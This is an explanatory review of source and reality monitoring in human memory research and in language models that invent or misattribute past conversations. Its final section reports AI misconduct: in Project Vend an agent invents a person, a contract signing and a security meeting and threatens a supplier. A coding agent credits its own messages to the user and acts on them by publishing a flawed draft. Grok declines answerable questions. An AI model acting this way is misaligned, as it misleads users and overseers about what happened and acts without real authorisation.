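# Source and reality monitoring in language models that confabulate past interactions

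## Remembered, imagined or told: the question and the terms it needs

Source monitoring is what psychologists call judging where a memory or thought came from, such as whether one saw a thing, heard about it, dreamt it or made it up. People sometimes get this wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors that look much the same. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a dinner, and the reply includes the sentence "As you told me last Tuesday, your sister is allergic to nuts, so I have left out the satay." The user may have said so on Tuesday. The chatbot may instead have raised the possibility of an allergy itself, and the user never answered. It may also have made up both the Tuesday conversation and the sister.

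The words on the screen are identical in all these cases but have different origins, and it is an open question how far anything inside the model varies with that origin. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) warn in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* that a chatbot unable to tell its own output from the user's words will take its own mistakes for facts that the user supplied. There is also a philosophical question about whether a system that could tell the difference would thereby count as remembering.

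### What people monitor

Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* describes everyday cases in which people must decide whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it, or whether they saw the defendant holding a knife or heard about the knife afterwards. Mistakes can be as trivial as telling a joke to the person it came from, or as grave as taking a dream of sexual abuse for a memory of a real event. *Source monitoring and memory distortion* (Johnson, 1997) adds cases in which people confuse what they saw with what someone suggested to them.

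Garrison, Moseley and colleagues (2017), in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, sort these judgements by what the person has to tell apart:

- External source monitoring separates one outside source from another, for instance whether a picture appeared on the left or the right of a screen.
- Internal source monitoring separates two things that the person produced, such as a sentence spoken aloud and a sentence said only in the head.
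- Reality monitoring runs across the border between the two. Did I say that, or did someone else? Did it happen, or did I dream it?

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring in 1981. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay later defined it as "discriminating memories of internally generated information from memories of externally derived information", a definition Arnould quotes in the thesaurus entry *reality monitoring*. According to their later, wider framework, memories carry no label naming their source, so people have to infer it.

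Remembering something is different from knowing the source of the memory. Kuhlmann, Symeonidou and colleagues (2021), in *Remembering and reconstructing episodic context*, call what someone said the item and who said it the source. An experiment by Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, shows the difference. Forty-five people studied familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes they saw or heard both words, and sometimes they got only the first and had to supply the second themselves. Later they were given the first word again and had to say whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never met the pair at all. They recognised pairs they had completed themselves better than pairs they had received whole (89.8 per cent against 82.8, after a correction for guessing). But when they mistook the source, they more often took an imagined word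 for a perceived one than the reverse.

Kuhlmann and colleagues also warn that a correct answer about the source can come from memory or from an educated guess, which matters for any test of a model. Facts about a user's sister, for example, nearly always come from the user, so a chatbot that credits the user with every such fact will usually be right, even if it has not kept track of where the facts came from.

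### How a language model comes to speak of the past

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The weights normally stay fixed after training. To produce a reply, software feeds the model some text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The sentence about the sister was produced by this process, and would have been whether or not anyone had spoken on Tuesday.

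A model's context window holds the input text and the reply as it grows. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a developer documentation page for the Claude models, describes the window as everything the model can consult while it writes, as distinct from its training data. A chat appears in the window as a transcript divided into user turns and assistant turns, which contain the model's replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service keeps no conversation between requests by default, so the application sends the whole history each time. On the tenth turn, the model therefore has its nine earlier replies as text in the same transcript as the user's words, with turn markers to tell the two apart. A person who made up a word an hour ago has some trace of making it up, whereas the model has the word itself, alongside the words the user supplied.

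The transcript is also less reliable than a diary. When a chat grows long, the service may replace its early turns with a summary, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first. A developer can also write assistant turns by hand, and the model receives them in the same form as its real ones. In the broad sense, a prefill is any text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Anthropic uses the word only for such text in the last position, which the model then continues. Its service now rejects that kind of prefill for models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation, but it still accepts invented assistant turns earlier in the conversation.

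None of this gives the model access to last Tuesday's chat if that was a separate conversation. To provide that access, developers add a memory store, a database outside the model where software saves earlier conversations or notes on them. When the user writes, software searches the store and pastes what it finds into the window. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) gives the usual division into memory in the weights, memory in the prompt window and memory fetched from external storage. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) makes the same division and likens the window to human working memory. A bigger window does not make the store redundant because, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, it keeps nothing from one session to the next.

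Engineers often call such a store "episodic memory", which *AgentMemBench* (2026) describes as a record of past experiences. Psychologists use the phrase for a person's memory of events, which people expect to include who, where and when. Whether a searchable database should be called episodic memory is part of the dispute, so more neutral terms are useful here. A *record* is text of an earlier interaction that the model can use, either in its context window or in a store. Content about an earlier interaction is *retrieved* if it depends on a record of that interaction. It is *generated* if the model composes it from its weights and the prompt, without relying on such a record.

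Engineers ordinarily say that a model generates every word it outputs, including words it copies. The narrower sense of "generated" concerns what the content depends on. Ranjan and colleagues use "internally generated" for a word that the model made up earlier in a test. Once that word is in the context window, a later mention of it is retrieved.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts stored text, which people can see and edit, with methods that train new information into the weights. If a developer trained Tuesday's conversation into a model, a later mention of the allergy would depend on that conversation, though the model would have no text of it to consult. This case is harder to classify. The definitions count the mention as generated, but it fits awkwardly there because, unlike a pure invention, it would come from a real conversation.

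### Four origins and two errors

The sentence about the sister could have any of four origins.

1. The user's words. The chat has been running since Tuesday, the user wrote then that their sister cannot eat nuts, and the message is still in the window.
2. The model's own earlier words. On Tuesday the model suggested a menu without nuts "in case your sister has an allergy", and the user let it pass.
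3. A fetched record. Software found the note "sister: nut allergy" in the memory store and pasted it in. The note may go back to something the user wrote or to something the model wrote, and a note that short does not show which.
4. No record. Replies of this kind often mention a guest's allergy, and the model produced a fitting one, complete with a day of the week.

Software can attach provenance tags to stored text, labeling it with its author and date. These tags would settle the second and third cases. The fourth case has no text to label, so the missing tag is at best a clue.

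For now, we can set aside who spoke and ask whether the content is based on a record and whether the model presents it as based on one.

| True origin | The model presents it as retrieved ("as you told me") | The model presents it as generated ("here is an idea of mine") |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Correct | Internalising error |
| Generated | Externalising error | Correct |

The names of the errors come from experiments on people. In an externalising error, a person mistakes something they imagined for something they perceived, and an internalising error is the reverse. A chatbot makes an internalising error when it presents a recipe the user pasted in last week as a new suggestion. When people do this, psychologists call it cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism.

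A model can also rely on an accurate record but credit the wrong speaker, as in the second of the four cases. Psychologists would count this as an externalising error too, since the model attributes its own material to an outside source. But it needs a different remedy, because the model could in principle check the transcript to see who wrote the line, whereas an invented conversation has no line to check.

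An invented conversation is normally a *confabulation*, a false account of the past produced without intent to deceive and without awareness that it is false. But an invention can be true by luck. If a model invents a claim that the user mentioned an allergy last Tuesday, and the user did mention it in a chat they have since deleted, the claim is true but still invented. The term "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it refers to the coherent, confident stories that patients with certain kinds of brain damage or dementia tell about things that never happened. Applied to a model, it describes a similar pattern without implying a diagnosis. It also doesn't imply that the model has a mind, since a system with no intentions or awareness automatically meets the definition's conditions about intent and awareness.

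"Hallucination" is the more common word for a model's false statements, but it is too broad here. Ranjan and colleagues define the hallucinations of language models as outputs that match no verifiable external state, which covers wrong dates and invented citations as well as invented conversations. They even use "reading hallucination" for a model's failure to copy a word that the user has just supplied. In psychology, a hallucination is a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. The sentence about Tuesday is a mistake about the past, so "confabulation" describes it more precisely.

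### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester takes 200 sentences from a long chat, 100 by the user and 100 by the model, and asks the model of each one whether the user wrote it. A "yes" to one of the user's sentences is a *hit*. A "yes" to one of the model's own is a *false alarm*. Here are three imaginary models:

| | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Correct overall | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
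| Model A | 84 | 16 | 84% | 1.99 |
| Model B | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.05 |
| Model C | 98 | 98 | 50% | 0 |

Anyone who looked only at the user's sentences would rank C level with B and above A, though C says "yes" to nearly everything and tells nothing apart. That readiness to give one answer is *response bias*. The measure *d'* (say "d-prime") separates it from the ability to discriminate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

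Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 0.99 and 0.16 becomes about −0.99. For model A the difference is 1.99. The formula assumes that the evidence for each kind of sentence follows a bell curve of the same width. If so, A and B are about equally good at telling the sources apart, but B is much more likely to answer "you told me".

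Discrimination and bias can vary separately in people. *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (Bentall et al., 1991) describes two experiments in which people who hallucinate differed from controls in bias but not in perceptual sensitivity. A developer might shift a chatbot's bias with one line of instructions ("when unsure, do not claim that the user said it") and reduce false alarms without making the model any better at identifying who said what.

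What counts as a hit depends on the question. Garrison, Bond and colleagues use the same terms for memory of the item, so a hit in their recognition scores is an old word recognised as old, even if the person then gives the wrong source for it.

### Would a source signal mark remembering?

A *source signal* is any state of a system that varies with whether the system retrieved or generated its content, and that the system can use. A model with a reliable source signal could use it to distinguish a retrieved statement about last Tuesday from an invented one, and could withhold the statement if the signal did not mark it as retrieved.

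Higher-order theories of consciousness give a reason to think that this would matter for more than accuracy. They claim that a mental state is conscious when the system that has it also represents itself, in a suitable way, as being in that state. A perception without such a representation might still guide behaviour, but it would be unconscious. A source signal looks like a candidate for this kind of representation because it seems to classify one of the system's own states as a memory or as something made up. Whether language models form higher-order representations at all is unsettled, as acknowledged in the theoretical work that Ranjan and colleagues cite.

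Would a reliable source signal make a model's true report of last Tuesday a case of remembering? The deflationary answer compares the signal to a provenance tag. Such a tag varies with where text came from, and software can use it, but hardly anyone would say that a date stamp turns a database lookup into recollection. If a model's source signal is just a provenance tag inside the network, it may be only useful bookkeeping. Part of the answer depends on whether the signal concerns the model's own states or only the text in its context window.

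## How people judge where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay published a theory called the source-monitoring framework in 1993. It holds that human memories have no markers of where they came from, so people have to judge a memory's source by what the memory itself is like. A chat transcript, by contrast, marks who wrote each turn.

The theory grew out of a worry about how freely people add to what they remember. In her column *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson recalls experiments with John Bransford in which people heard a story about a spy who threw a secret document into the fireplace just in time. Afterwards they were likely to "recognise" a statement that the spy had burned the document, although the story didn't say whether the fire was lit. People follow a story by filling in what it leaves out, and later they remember the added details as part of the story. Johnson's explanation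 for why people don't believe everything they construct was that they check their memories, usually well enough.

### The features people go by

Garrison and colleagues sort the features of a memory into four groups:

- Sensory detail, such as a colour or the pitch of a voice.
- Context, meaning where and when the thing happened.
- Meaning and emotion.
- Traces of the person's own mental work, such as reasoning, picturing a scene or searching for a word. Psychologists call these *cognitive operations*.

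Memories of things people perceived tend to have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of things they imagined tend to have more traces of mental work. Suppose a man planning a dinner half remembers that his sister is allergic to nuts. If he also remembers her voice on the phone and the railway platform where he took the call, he will conclude that she told him. If he instead remembers going through the guest list and wondering who might have an allergy, he will conclude that he only considered the possibility. People can also use such details to tell one outside source from another. Someone who remembers the sound of a news report but no pictures will probably conclude that it came from the radio.

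These differences hold only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, as Johnson and Mitchell point out in *Source Monitoring*, so a person who sorts memories by their features will sometimes mistake their source. The framework predicts more errors when imagined and perceived memories are more alike, and experimenters have made them more alike in several ways.

One way to make people confuse what they imagined with what they perceived is to make the two more alike. In an experiment by Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. Those who imagined the words in the speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that they had heard them than those who imagined them in their own voice. An older method asks people to judge how often they saw something. In *Are there developmental differences in reality-monitoring?*, Johnson,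 Raye and colleagues (1979) showed schoolchildren and college students pictures of familiar objects one, two or three times. Between viewings, the participants imagined each picture up to three times, and at the end they judged how often they had seen it. In a related experiment that Johnson, Foley and Leach describe, people's estimates of how often they had seen a picture rose with the number of times they had imagined it. People with good visual imagery confused seeing and imagining more than people with poor imagery, presumably because their imagined pictures had more of the detail of real ones.

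People are more likely to mistake something they imagined for something they saw if it was easy to imagine, because the memory then holds few traces of mental effort. For example, people find it easier to imagine the missing half of a shape when the whole is symmetrical about a vertical line, like a butterfly, than when the line of symmetry is horizontal. Experimenters showed people whole and half shapes and told some of them to imagine the halves as complete. Those people had more trouble than a control group remembering which shapes had been whole, but only when the shapes were easy to complete.

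Mental effort doesn't help everyone recognize what they produced themselves, though. In the 1991 study by Bentall et al., people answered easy and difficult clues and came back a week later to say which words were their own answers. Patients who hallucinated were especially likely to misattribute their own answers when the clues had been difficult. Those answers should have carried the strongest traces of effort, which suggests that these patients either don't store the traces or don't use them.

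An imagined thing can also take on detail from something else that really happened. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have seen an imagined object if it looked like an object they had seen or was related to one in meaning. The more lookalikes they had seen, the more errors they made. Johnson and colleagues (2000), in *Cross modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, found a similar effect across the senses. People more often falsely remembered seeing an event when they had pictured it and actually heard it than when they had only pictured it or had imagined both the sight and the sound. The real sound apparently made the imagined sight more believable.

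People also rely on beliefs about their own memory. Many assume that they would remember coming up with something themselves, so when a word seems familiar but they don't remember thinking of it, they conclude that it came from someone else. Garrison and colleagues call this the "it had to be you" effect and suggest it as one reason healthy people make more externalising errors than internalising ones.

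### Where to draw the line

Suppose, for illustration, that we could score every memory for detail on a single scale. Memories of perceived events average 6, memories of imagined events average 4, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are two standard deviations apart, so d' is 2.

A person who relies on this scale has to pick a cutoff and treat everything above it as real. With the cutoff at 5, halfway between the averages, they sort 84 per cent of each kind correctly. If they lower it to 4.5, they recognise 93 per cent of the perceived events but also mistake 31 per cent of the imagined ones for real ones. Moving the cutoff doesn't change the memories themselves, so d' is still 2.

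Where the cut should go depends on how common each kind of memory is. Suppose nine out of ten memories that come to mind in some situation are of real events. For a memory with detail score *x*, the odds that it is real are then

odds = 9 × e^(2(x − 5))

The factor of 9 is how much more common perceived events are than imagined ones, and the other factor is how much more likely that score is for a perceived event than for an imagined one. The odds are even at *x* = 5 − ln(9)/2, or about 3.9, and putting the cutoff there gives the fewest errors overall.

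| Cut | Perceived events called real | Imagined events called real | Errors per 100 memories (90 real, 10 imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 16 |
| 4.5 | 93% | 31% | 9 |
| 3.9 | 98% | 54% | 7 |

This person believes more than half of what they have imagined when they use the cutoff that minimises errors. So a high rate of false memories in an experiment doesn't show that a person's monitoring is broken. They may be using a rule that works well in ordinary life, where most of what they seem to remember did happen.

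Better imagery makes imagined events harder to tell from real ones, and no choice of cut can make up for that. If someone's imagined events average 5 instead of 4, d' falls to 1, and even the halfway cut sorts only 69 per cent of each kind correctly.

People weigh many features at once when they judge where a memory came from, rather than using a single scale, and researchers disagree about where expectations come in. In the example, the nine-to-one odds shift the judgement of every memory near the line. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* reviews experiments suggesting instead that expectations affect how people guess once their memory for the source has failed, but not the memory itself. This applies both to general knowledge about what usually goes with what and to the proportions that people met in the experiment.

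### Quick judgements and slow ones

People usually judge the source of a memory without noticing. If the memory is detailed and feels real, they treat it as real. Johnson and her colleagues call this a heuristic judgement. A systematic judgement takes longer, because the person searches for further memories and reasons about them. *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town that day and so rejects the memory. People can also be persuaded by outside evidence, such as an old train ticket from a trip they weren't sure they had made.

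People are more likely to make the effort to check where a memory came from when a mistake would have serious consequences. In the experiments on sights and sounds, Johnson and colleagues found that people made fewer source errors when they considered the possible sources or examined the features of their memories more carefully. People make more source errors when they are distracted or have a time limit during the test.

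People also take longer to identify the source of a memory than to recognise an item they have met before. In experiments from 1994, people saw or imagined pictures and later judged words, responding at a signal that came at varying delays after each word. They could reliably say whether an item was old before they could reliably say whether they had seen or imagined it. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, explain that, under the framework, a person can recognise an item from a rough impression but needs more complete information to name its source. People in the 1994 experiments also identified the source of imagined items sooner than that of perceived ones, as one would expect if the two rely on different kinds of information.

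All this checking happens after a memory has come to mind. Halamish and colleagues (2012), in *Source constrained recall*, call it back-end control and argue that memory researchers have concentrated on it and neglected front-end control, which people use before anything comes to mind. The man with the dinner to plan can try to recall what his sister said on the phone, rather than wait for thoughts about allergies and then check them. This makes his own worries less likely to come to mind.

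A research proposal in Grantome, a database of grants, challenges the framework more sharply. It accepts that the features of a memory matter but argues that laboratory conditions have exaggerated their importance. It predicts that people work out sources by reasoning whenever they can, and that some people in some situations store an explicit source tag and retrieve it later. The proposal reports no results, but the framework does not rule out tags, since a person can think "Anna told me this" while Anna is talking and later remember that thought. Johnson and Mitchell claim only that memories *typically* lack a single label.

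### What real and false memories are like

Johnson, Foley, Suengas and Raye introduced the Memory Characteristics Questionnaire in 1988 to test whether memories of real and imagined events differ as the theory requires. People recall an event and rate it on 39 scales, including how much they can see or hear, how clear the place and time are, and what they felt. They rated real events higher than imagined ones on sensory and contextual detail.

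Differences in importance can distort such comparisons. People will remember a wedding in more detail than a passing daydream partly because it mattered more. *Characteristics of Near-Death Experiences Memories as Compared to Real and Imagined Events* shows one way to deal with this. The researchers asked volunteers to choose events of similar emotional value and personal importance. Using a shortened questionnaire with 15 questions, the volunteers rated recent and old memories of real events, such as visits and social occasions, alongside dreams, fantasies and plans they had never carried out.

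False memories are a harder test than daydreams because the person believes them. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived James Deese's method of producing them with word lists. They read people lists such as "bed, rest, dream, tired, awake" and asked them to recall the words. People falsely recalled a related word that wasn't on the list, here "sleep", for 40 per cent of the lists in the first experiment and 55 per cent in the second. In *Evaluating characteristics of false memories* (1997), Mather, Henkel and Johnson had people rate such memories with the questionnaire. People reported less auditory detail for the false memories than for the true ones, and remembered fewer feelings and reactions to the words.

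There is usually some difference between true and false memories that a careful person could find. But a difference that holds on average is little help in judging any one memory, and some false memories are rich in detail. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the unreal*, mention a witness who described a nonexistent tape recorder as small, black, in a case and without a visible antenna.

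### Imagination inflation

If imagining something produces material that resembles a memory, then imagining a childhood event should make people more confident that it happened. Maryanne Garry, Charles Manning, Elizabeth Loftus and Steven Sherman tested this in 1996. People rated how confident they were that certain things had happened to them as children, such as being rescued by a lifeguard or breaking a window with a hand. They then imagined some of the events they had rated as unlikely. When they rated the events again, their confidence had risen more for the ones they had imagined than for the others. Psychologists call this *imagination inflation*.

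A 2001 critique attributed the result to regression to the mean. A rating at the bottom of a scale is often low partly by chance, so the next rating tends to be higher whatever happens in between. Garry and her colleagues agreed that their data showed some regression. But regression should have raised ratings just as much for events nobody imagined, and those ratings rose less.

The 1996 design also can't rule out that imagining helped some volunteers recover true memories, because nobody knows what really happened in their childhoods. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger avoided this problem in 1998 by having people perform small actions in the laboratory, such as breaking a toothpick, so that there was a record of what each person had done. The participants later imagined performing other actions. When they then saw a list of actions, they claimed to have performed ones they had only imagined more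 often than ones they had neither performed nor imagined. Recovered memory is an unlikely explanation for these false claims.

Why it happens is less clear. According to the framework, people remember what they imagined but lose track of where it came from, and sensory detail makes the mistake more likely. But people also become more confident that an event happened after explaining how it could have happened or paraphrasing a description of it, and neither requires a vivid picture. A rival theory fits those results better. It holds that thinking about an event makes it easier to think about again, and that people mistake this ease for familiarity with something real. Bruce Whittlesea found a similar effect with single words. People who read "The stormy seas tossed the BOAT" were more likely to believe, wrongly, that they had seen "boat" on an earlier list than they were with a word that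 was less predictable from its sentence. Defenders of the framework can reasonably treat ease as another feature that people use to judge a source, but each feature they add makes the framework harder to refute.

### Cryptomnesia

Cryptomnesia is the opposite mistake, in which people take something they remember for a new idea of their own. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, Mitchell and MacPherson (2017) ask their fellow researchers to think of their last sudden insight about some data and consider how they know it wasn't something a colleague said in the corridor.

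In a 1993 study at Stanford University, Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a computer finding solutions to a word puzzle. Later the players had to list the solutions they had found or come up with new ones, and say how confident they were about where each came from. When players mistakenly gave an old solution as new, it was more likely to be the computer's if they were very sure it was new, and more likely to be their own if they said they were guessing. This fits the idea that people remember enough of the work of finding a solution to doubt that it is new.

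In a follow-up, players answered a question about each word as it came up, either about its length or about whether it had a positive meaning. They plagiarised much more after the questions about length. Thinking about a word's meaning presumably gives people more to remember it by, including more that would later help them recall where it came from.

Cryptomnesia seems to conflict with the "it had to be you" effect, since a memory without traces of effort should seem like someone else's. The difference may lie in what people are doing at the time. Someone trying to think of new ideas is already working hard, so if an old idea comes to mind, they can easily mistake it for a product of that work.

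### Brain imaging

Johnson and Mitchell give two parts of the brain different roles in source memory. The hippocampus binds the features of an event together, so that the voice on the phone stays linked to the news about the nuts. Regions at the front of the brain evaluate what a person remembers. People with frontal damage can have severe trouble identifying where their memories came from, and scans of healthy people show frontal activity while they judge sources.

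Research on reality monitoring has focused mostly on the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the middle of the forehead. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, pooled brain-scanning studies to test how well the evidence supports this area's role. Nine studies, with a total of 172 healthy participants, met their criteria. In each study, participants had perceived some items and produced others themselves, and the researchers scanned them while they recalled which were which.

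Lavallé and colleagues did find more activity in this area when people recalled what they had produced themselves than what came from outside. The same was true of part of the cerebellum and a small region towards the side of the brain. But the analysis compares thousands of locations, some of which will differ by chance, and none of these three differences remained significant after a statistical correction for this. The only one that did was lower activity in nerve fibres around the front of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and nobody had predicted that result.

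That is weak support for the area's reputation, but nine studies are too few to dismiss its role. Lavallé and colleagues also had to exclude studies that looked only at regions chosen in advance, and many of those studies had found the expected difference. They cite work in which stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex improved people's reality monitoring, which is causal evidence that scans can't provide. They favour the view that the area has a higher-order role, weighing sensory signals against signs of mental control. Some theories of consciousness propose a similar mechanism for present perception.

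The exact role of the anterior prefrontal cortex also depends on which judgment researchers ask people to make. *Separable forms of reality monitoring supported by anterior prefrontal cortex* compared two standard tasks in the same people, one about whether they had perceived or imagined something and one about whether they or the experimenter had performed an action. Brain activity differed between the tasks only in the medial anterior prefrontal cortex, so the two judgments are evidently not quite the same.

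King, Schubert and Miller (2015), in *Lateral posterior parietal activity during reality monitoring*, describe a region further back in the brain that responded strongly when people recognised things they had seen but not things they had only imagined. Other findings make it harder to treat brain activity as a marker of real memories. Mitchell and MacPherson report a study in which true and false memories of where something had been produced similar activity in the parahippocampal cortex, next to the hippocampus. In another, people's false memories included details from a related event, and parahippocampal activity was even higher for these than for true memories, though the hippocampus itself was more active for correct answers. The false memories in that study may have contained real details that people no longer connected to the right event.

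In studies that Mitchell and MacPherson review, patients with damage to the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, named sources as accurately as healthy people but were less confident in their answers. In one study, even when they correctly reported both an item's colour and where it had appeared, they were less likely than healthy people to say that they *remembered* it. People can apparently identify a source correctly without having the experience of remembering.

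### Patients who confabulate

Some patients with frontal damage tell false stories about their own past, ranging from the mundane to the bizarre. Johnson notes in her column that such damage sometimes leaves people unaware that anything is wrong, or aware but unconcerned. The three main explanations overlap but attribute these stories to different faults.

Defenders of the source-monitoring framework think that confabulating patients fail to evaluate what comes to mind. Everyone has stray thoughts, fantasies and scraps of old memories, and a healthy person recognises them as such. Garrison and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A patient may mistake a present thought or fantasy for fact, which would produce bizarre stories with no basis in memory. Or an old memory may come back with too little information about its source, and the patient applies it to the present. This explanation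 works best for fantastic confabulations, because it doesn't require the false material to have ever been a memory. It also treats confabulation as an extreme form of errors that everyone makes.

Other researchers, including the psychologist Morris Moscovitch, attribute confabulation to faulty strategic retrieval, the deliberate search people need when an answer doesn't come to them. To say what they did last Tuesday, most people have to find a starting point, follow it up and reject answers that can't be right. Like the framework, this account includes checking, but it adds the search that comes first, the front-end control that Halamish and colleagues describe. A patient who searches badly may have nothing suitable to check. The account also covers general knowledge, which often isn't tied to an event whose source a person could get wrong.

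*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) tested that extension with misleading statements, such as one about Moses taking a pair of every animal onto the Ark. Many healthy people agree with this, although they know it was Noah. Since the statement supplies the answer, the task needs little searching and mainly tests checking. The researchers varied how close the wrong answer was in meaning to the right one. When the two were close, patients with and without confabulation both had more trouble than healthy people. Only the confabulating patients also accepted unrelated answers unusually often. So their checking failed even for obvious errors, and on facts unrelated to their own lives. The experiment provides little evidence about whether they also search badly.

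The third explanation comes from Armin Schnider, a Swiss neurologist who focused on patients who act on their false beliefs. One woman in hospital insisted that she had to go home and feed her baby, who had grown up long before. Her belief was out of date rather than invented. Schnider proposed that the brain normally suppresses memories that have no bearing on the present before the person becomes aware of them. He argued that in patients like this one, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, or to areas connected with it stops this suppression.

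He tested the idea by showing patients a series of pictures and asking them to point out any that appeared twice. Later he showed the same pictures again and asked only about repeats within the new run. By then every picture was familiar, so patients had to ignore familiarity from the earlier run. Patients who confabulated spontaneously gave many more false alarms in the later run. Patients with severe amnesia who did not confabulate spontaneously did not show this increase, which makes it hard to attribute the errors to poor memory alone.

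Schnider's account explains better than the other two why these patients act on what they say and why their stories so often consist of real but outdated pieces of their lives. It explains little about the Moses statements or stories that resemble nothing in the patient's past. Prompting patients to check their memories more carefully might help as a treatment if the problem is that they evaluate them badly. But if the fault comes before awareness, as Schnider proposes, an outdated memory will already feel like the present by the time they start checking, and they may see no reason to doubt it.

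## How language models invent and misattribute past interactions

Some of Schnider's patients acted on their false beliefs about the past. A language model can do that too if a developer connects it to tools, such as email or a database, that let its output affect things outside the chat. Developers call such a system an agent. The best-documented case of an agent inventing its own past involved one that was running a small shop.

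### Claudius

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 sell snacks from a refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report from that June, describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for suppliers on the web, set prices, chatted with customers on Slack and emailed Andon Labs when it needed someone to restock the shelves. The shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, so Claudius also had a tool for keeping notes.

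On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight, it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign the original contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

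The episode ended with another invention. Claudius's notes described a meeting at which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

All three events are confabulations as defined earlier, and Claudius presented each as something it had a record of. It invented the contract signing and the security meeting after people had challenged it. Defending one invented event may require inventing others, so correcting an agent may sometimes produce more false history, although one episode can't show how often. Only the meeting went into the notes, where Claudius could later read about it alongside its real cash balances.

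Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It mentions that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was really using Slack, but doesn't claim this was the cause.

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December follow-up, covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, better inventory records and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic reports no other invention like Sarah, but it doesn't say whether anyone looked for smaller ones, and it changed the model, tools and instructions together. Claudius was still easy to mislead about past events. During a vote to name a new "CEO" agent, an employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted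 this without evidence.

### Messages credited to the wrong person

More recent reports describe a different error, in which the model attributes existing words to the wrong speaker. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst mistakes. The agent found five, then produced a message saying the mistakes were intentional and telling it to deploy the article, and published the draft with the mistakes. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" On another occasion, it asked whether to repeat a flight search and then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, adding that he would check the missing routes himself.

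This is a single user's unverified account, with screenshots. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) adds a few more accounts, which are also unverified. In one, Claude told itself to shut down a server and then told the user that they had given the instruction. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

Dwyer suspects the harness, the software that passes text between the user, the model and its tools. If the harness put the model's own message in a user turn, then the model correctly read a mislabelled transcript. But some of Dwyer's readers had seen similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, and it seemed to happen more when a conversation had nearly filled the context window. That would fit the model itself misattributing messages. Deciding between these explanations would require the exact text the model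 received, including the turn markers, which a screenshot of the chat doesn't show.

### Records that a model doubts or loses

The opposite mistake is to deny or doubt something that is in the record. Dwyer reports that his agent did this when it disowned a message it had just written. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. Chanhnourack, who develops a memory product, tested it on LongMemEval-S, a standard set of 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 40 to 60 chat sessions. For each question, the product selects up to 16 sessions and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

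Grok 4.6 answered 476 questions correctly in one run and 474 in another. At its maximum reasoning setting, it answered 461 and 465 correctly. Chanhnourack examined 20 questions that Grok newly got wrong in the first maximum-reasoning run. For four of them, the final answer was unchanged but the grading model scored it differently. In 15 of the other 16, Grok was too cautious. It declined to answer when the evidence was there, left valid items out of a count, or hedged a correct answer. The longer reasoning may not have caused the lower scores, because the maximum-reasoning runs also gave Grok different tools and connected to it in a different way.

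A memory system can also lose a record, and then the model is right to say it has none. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) reports a case similar to the dinner example. A memory system had filed a permanent allergy in a slot meant for the user's current state of health, so when the user caught a cold, the cold replaced the allergy. A chatbot using that memory could recommend the satay and truthfully say that it had no record of an allergy.

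### How an invented past gets written

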